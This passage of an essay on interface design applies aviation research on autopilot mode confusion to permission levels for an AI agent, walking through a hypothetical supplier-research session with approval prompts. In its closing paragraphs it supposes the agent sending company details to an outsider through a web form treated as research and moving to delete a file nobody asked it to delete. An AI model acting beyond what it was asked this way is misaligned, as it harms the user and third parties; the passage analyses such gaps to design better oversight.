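Updating the label after the answer would show the correct level, but the user still couldn't have predicted the change, and the agent might edit a file before the user looked up. A notice beside the question, such as "Answering will start the work", would solve this by dividing plan-only mode into two states the user can distinguish. Degani and colleagues give a procedure for finding the least information a display needs for users to make the necessary predictions. The simplest repair is to stop answers from changing the mode. The user would then have to press a button before the agent started work, and the three combinations that could still occur would all be correct.

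Degani and colleagues used the method on the autopilot of a real airliner. As the aircraft approaches its selected altitude, the autopilot starts to level it off. If the pilot then selects a different altitude, the aircraft may go to it or may continue climbing with no upper limit. The result depends on the altitude at which the aircraft started to level off, and no display shows that altitude. The training manual also described the rule incorrectly for some altitudes.

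A pilot's report shows what such a change can lead to. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet had reached 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected the new altitude, but the aircraft had already started to level off and kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. This crew could have worked out from the manual that the aircraft wouldn't level off, but the manual would have given them the wrong answer in other cases, when the new altitude was only slightly below the aircraft.

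Software can do part of the checking. NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used it to explore a simplified model of a regional jet's automation. Rosenkrans reports that this partial analysis found hidden modes, controls that the system ignored and unexpected ways of entering or leaving unusual modes.

Feary tested whether such warnings identify what confuses people. He built a tool that counts five kinds of design weakness, including controls that do different things in different modes and changes that happen without the user acting. Eighteen pilots then used prototypes of a remote control and an autopilot. The tool's counts correlated strongly with the pilots' difficulty in predicting the autopilot's behaviour (rank correlation 0.95), but this result is based on only four questions. The correlation with success at autopilot tasks was a weak 0.53. People can sometimes complete a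 task without understanding the machine, so this kind of check is better at finding likely surprises than at estimating their harm.

An agent is harder to check than an autopilot because the method assumes that the machine always responds the same way to the same event. This is usually true of permission software but not of an AI model. A designer could describe a classifier as able to allow or block any action it reviews, and the check would then correctly show that users can't predict whether any of those actions will be allowed. To pass, the product would need some fixed rules that the classifier can't override, such as always asking before an email leaves the company.

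### The supplier session with the remedies combined

Suppose the user in the supplier session chooses three levels at the start: research needs no approval, file changes need a report afterwards, and email needs approval. The software applies the email level to anything the agent does with the email account, however the agent classifies its current task. It also requires approval for any irreversible deletion. Only the user can loosen these settings. Each approval to send an email covers one message to its named recipients. A line beside the agent's latest work shows what the agent may do next.

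| Steps | What the line shows | Request for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Research: acts without asking | None |
| 6 and 7 | Files: makes changes, then reports | None |
| 8 | Deletion: asks first | Delete the old price sheet? |
| 9 | Email: asks first | Start an email to the sales team? |
| 10 | Email: asks first | Send this message to these colleagues? |
| 11 | Email: asks first | Send this reply to a supplier outside the company? |
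| 12 | Research: acts without asking | None |

The agent makes four requests, as many as it would under the current task's level with an added rule for deletions, but the remedies make each approval harder to misuse. Approving the message at step 10 no longer lets the agent write to the supplier at step 11. A user who doesn't mind unsent drafts could remove the request at step 9, leaving three. The agent doesn't raise its own level when it goes back to acting freely at step 12, because the user chose that level for research and has just asked for more research.

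Some harmful actions would still get through. If the third supplier gave its prices only to people who filled in a form on its website, the agent might submit the company's details at step 4. This would send a message to an outsider, but the software would treat it as browser research. A rule covering every web form would catch it, but would also trigger a request each time the agent used a search box. The agent could also enter a wrong price at step 6, and a salesperson might quote it to a customer before the user read the report.

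The reply at step 11 could still reveal other suppliers' discounts if the user approved it without reading. With only four requests, a careful user might read them all. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session, and the reply would look much less alarming than that command.

A user who left after the first message would also come back to find the agent stuck at step 8, waiting for permission to delete a file nobody had asked it to delete, while the sales team still had the old prices. The agent could avoid some of the delay by leaving the file alone, but it would then have to stop at step 9. If the user had agreed to let it draft emails without sending them, it could at least have the email ready to approve.
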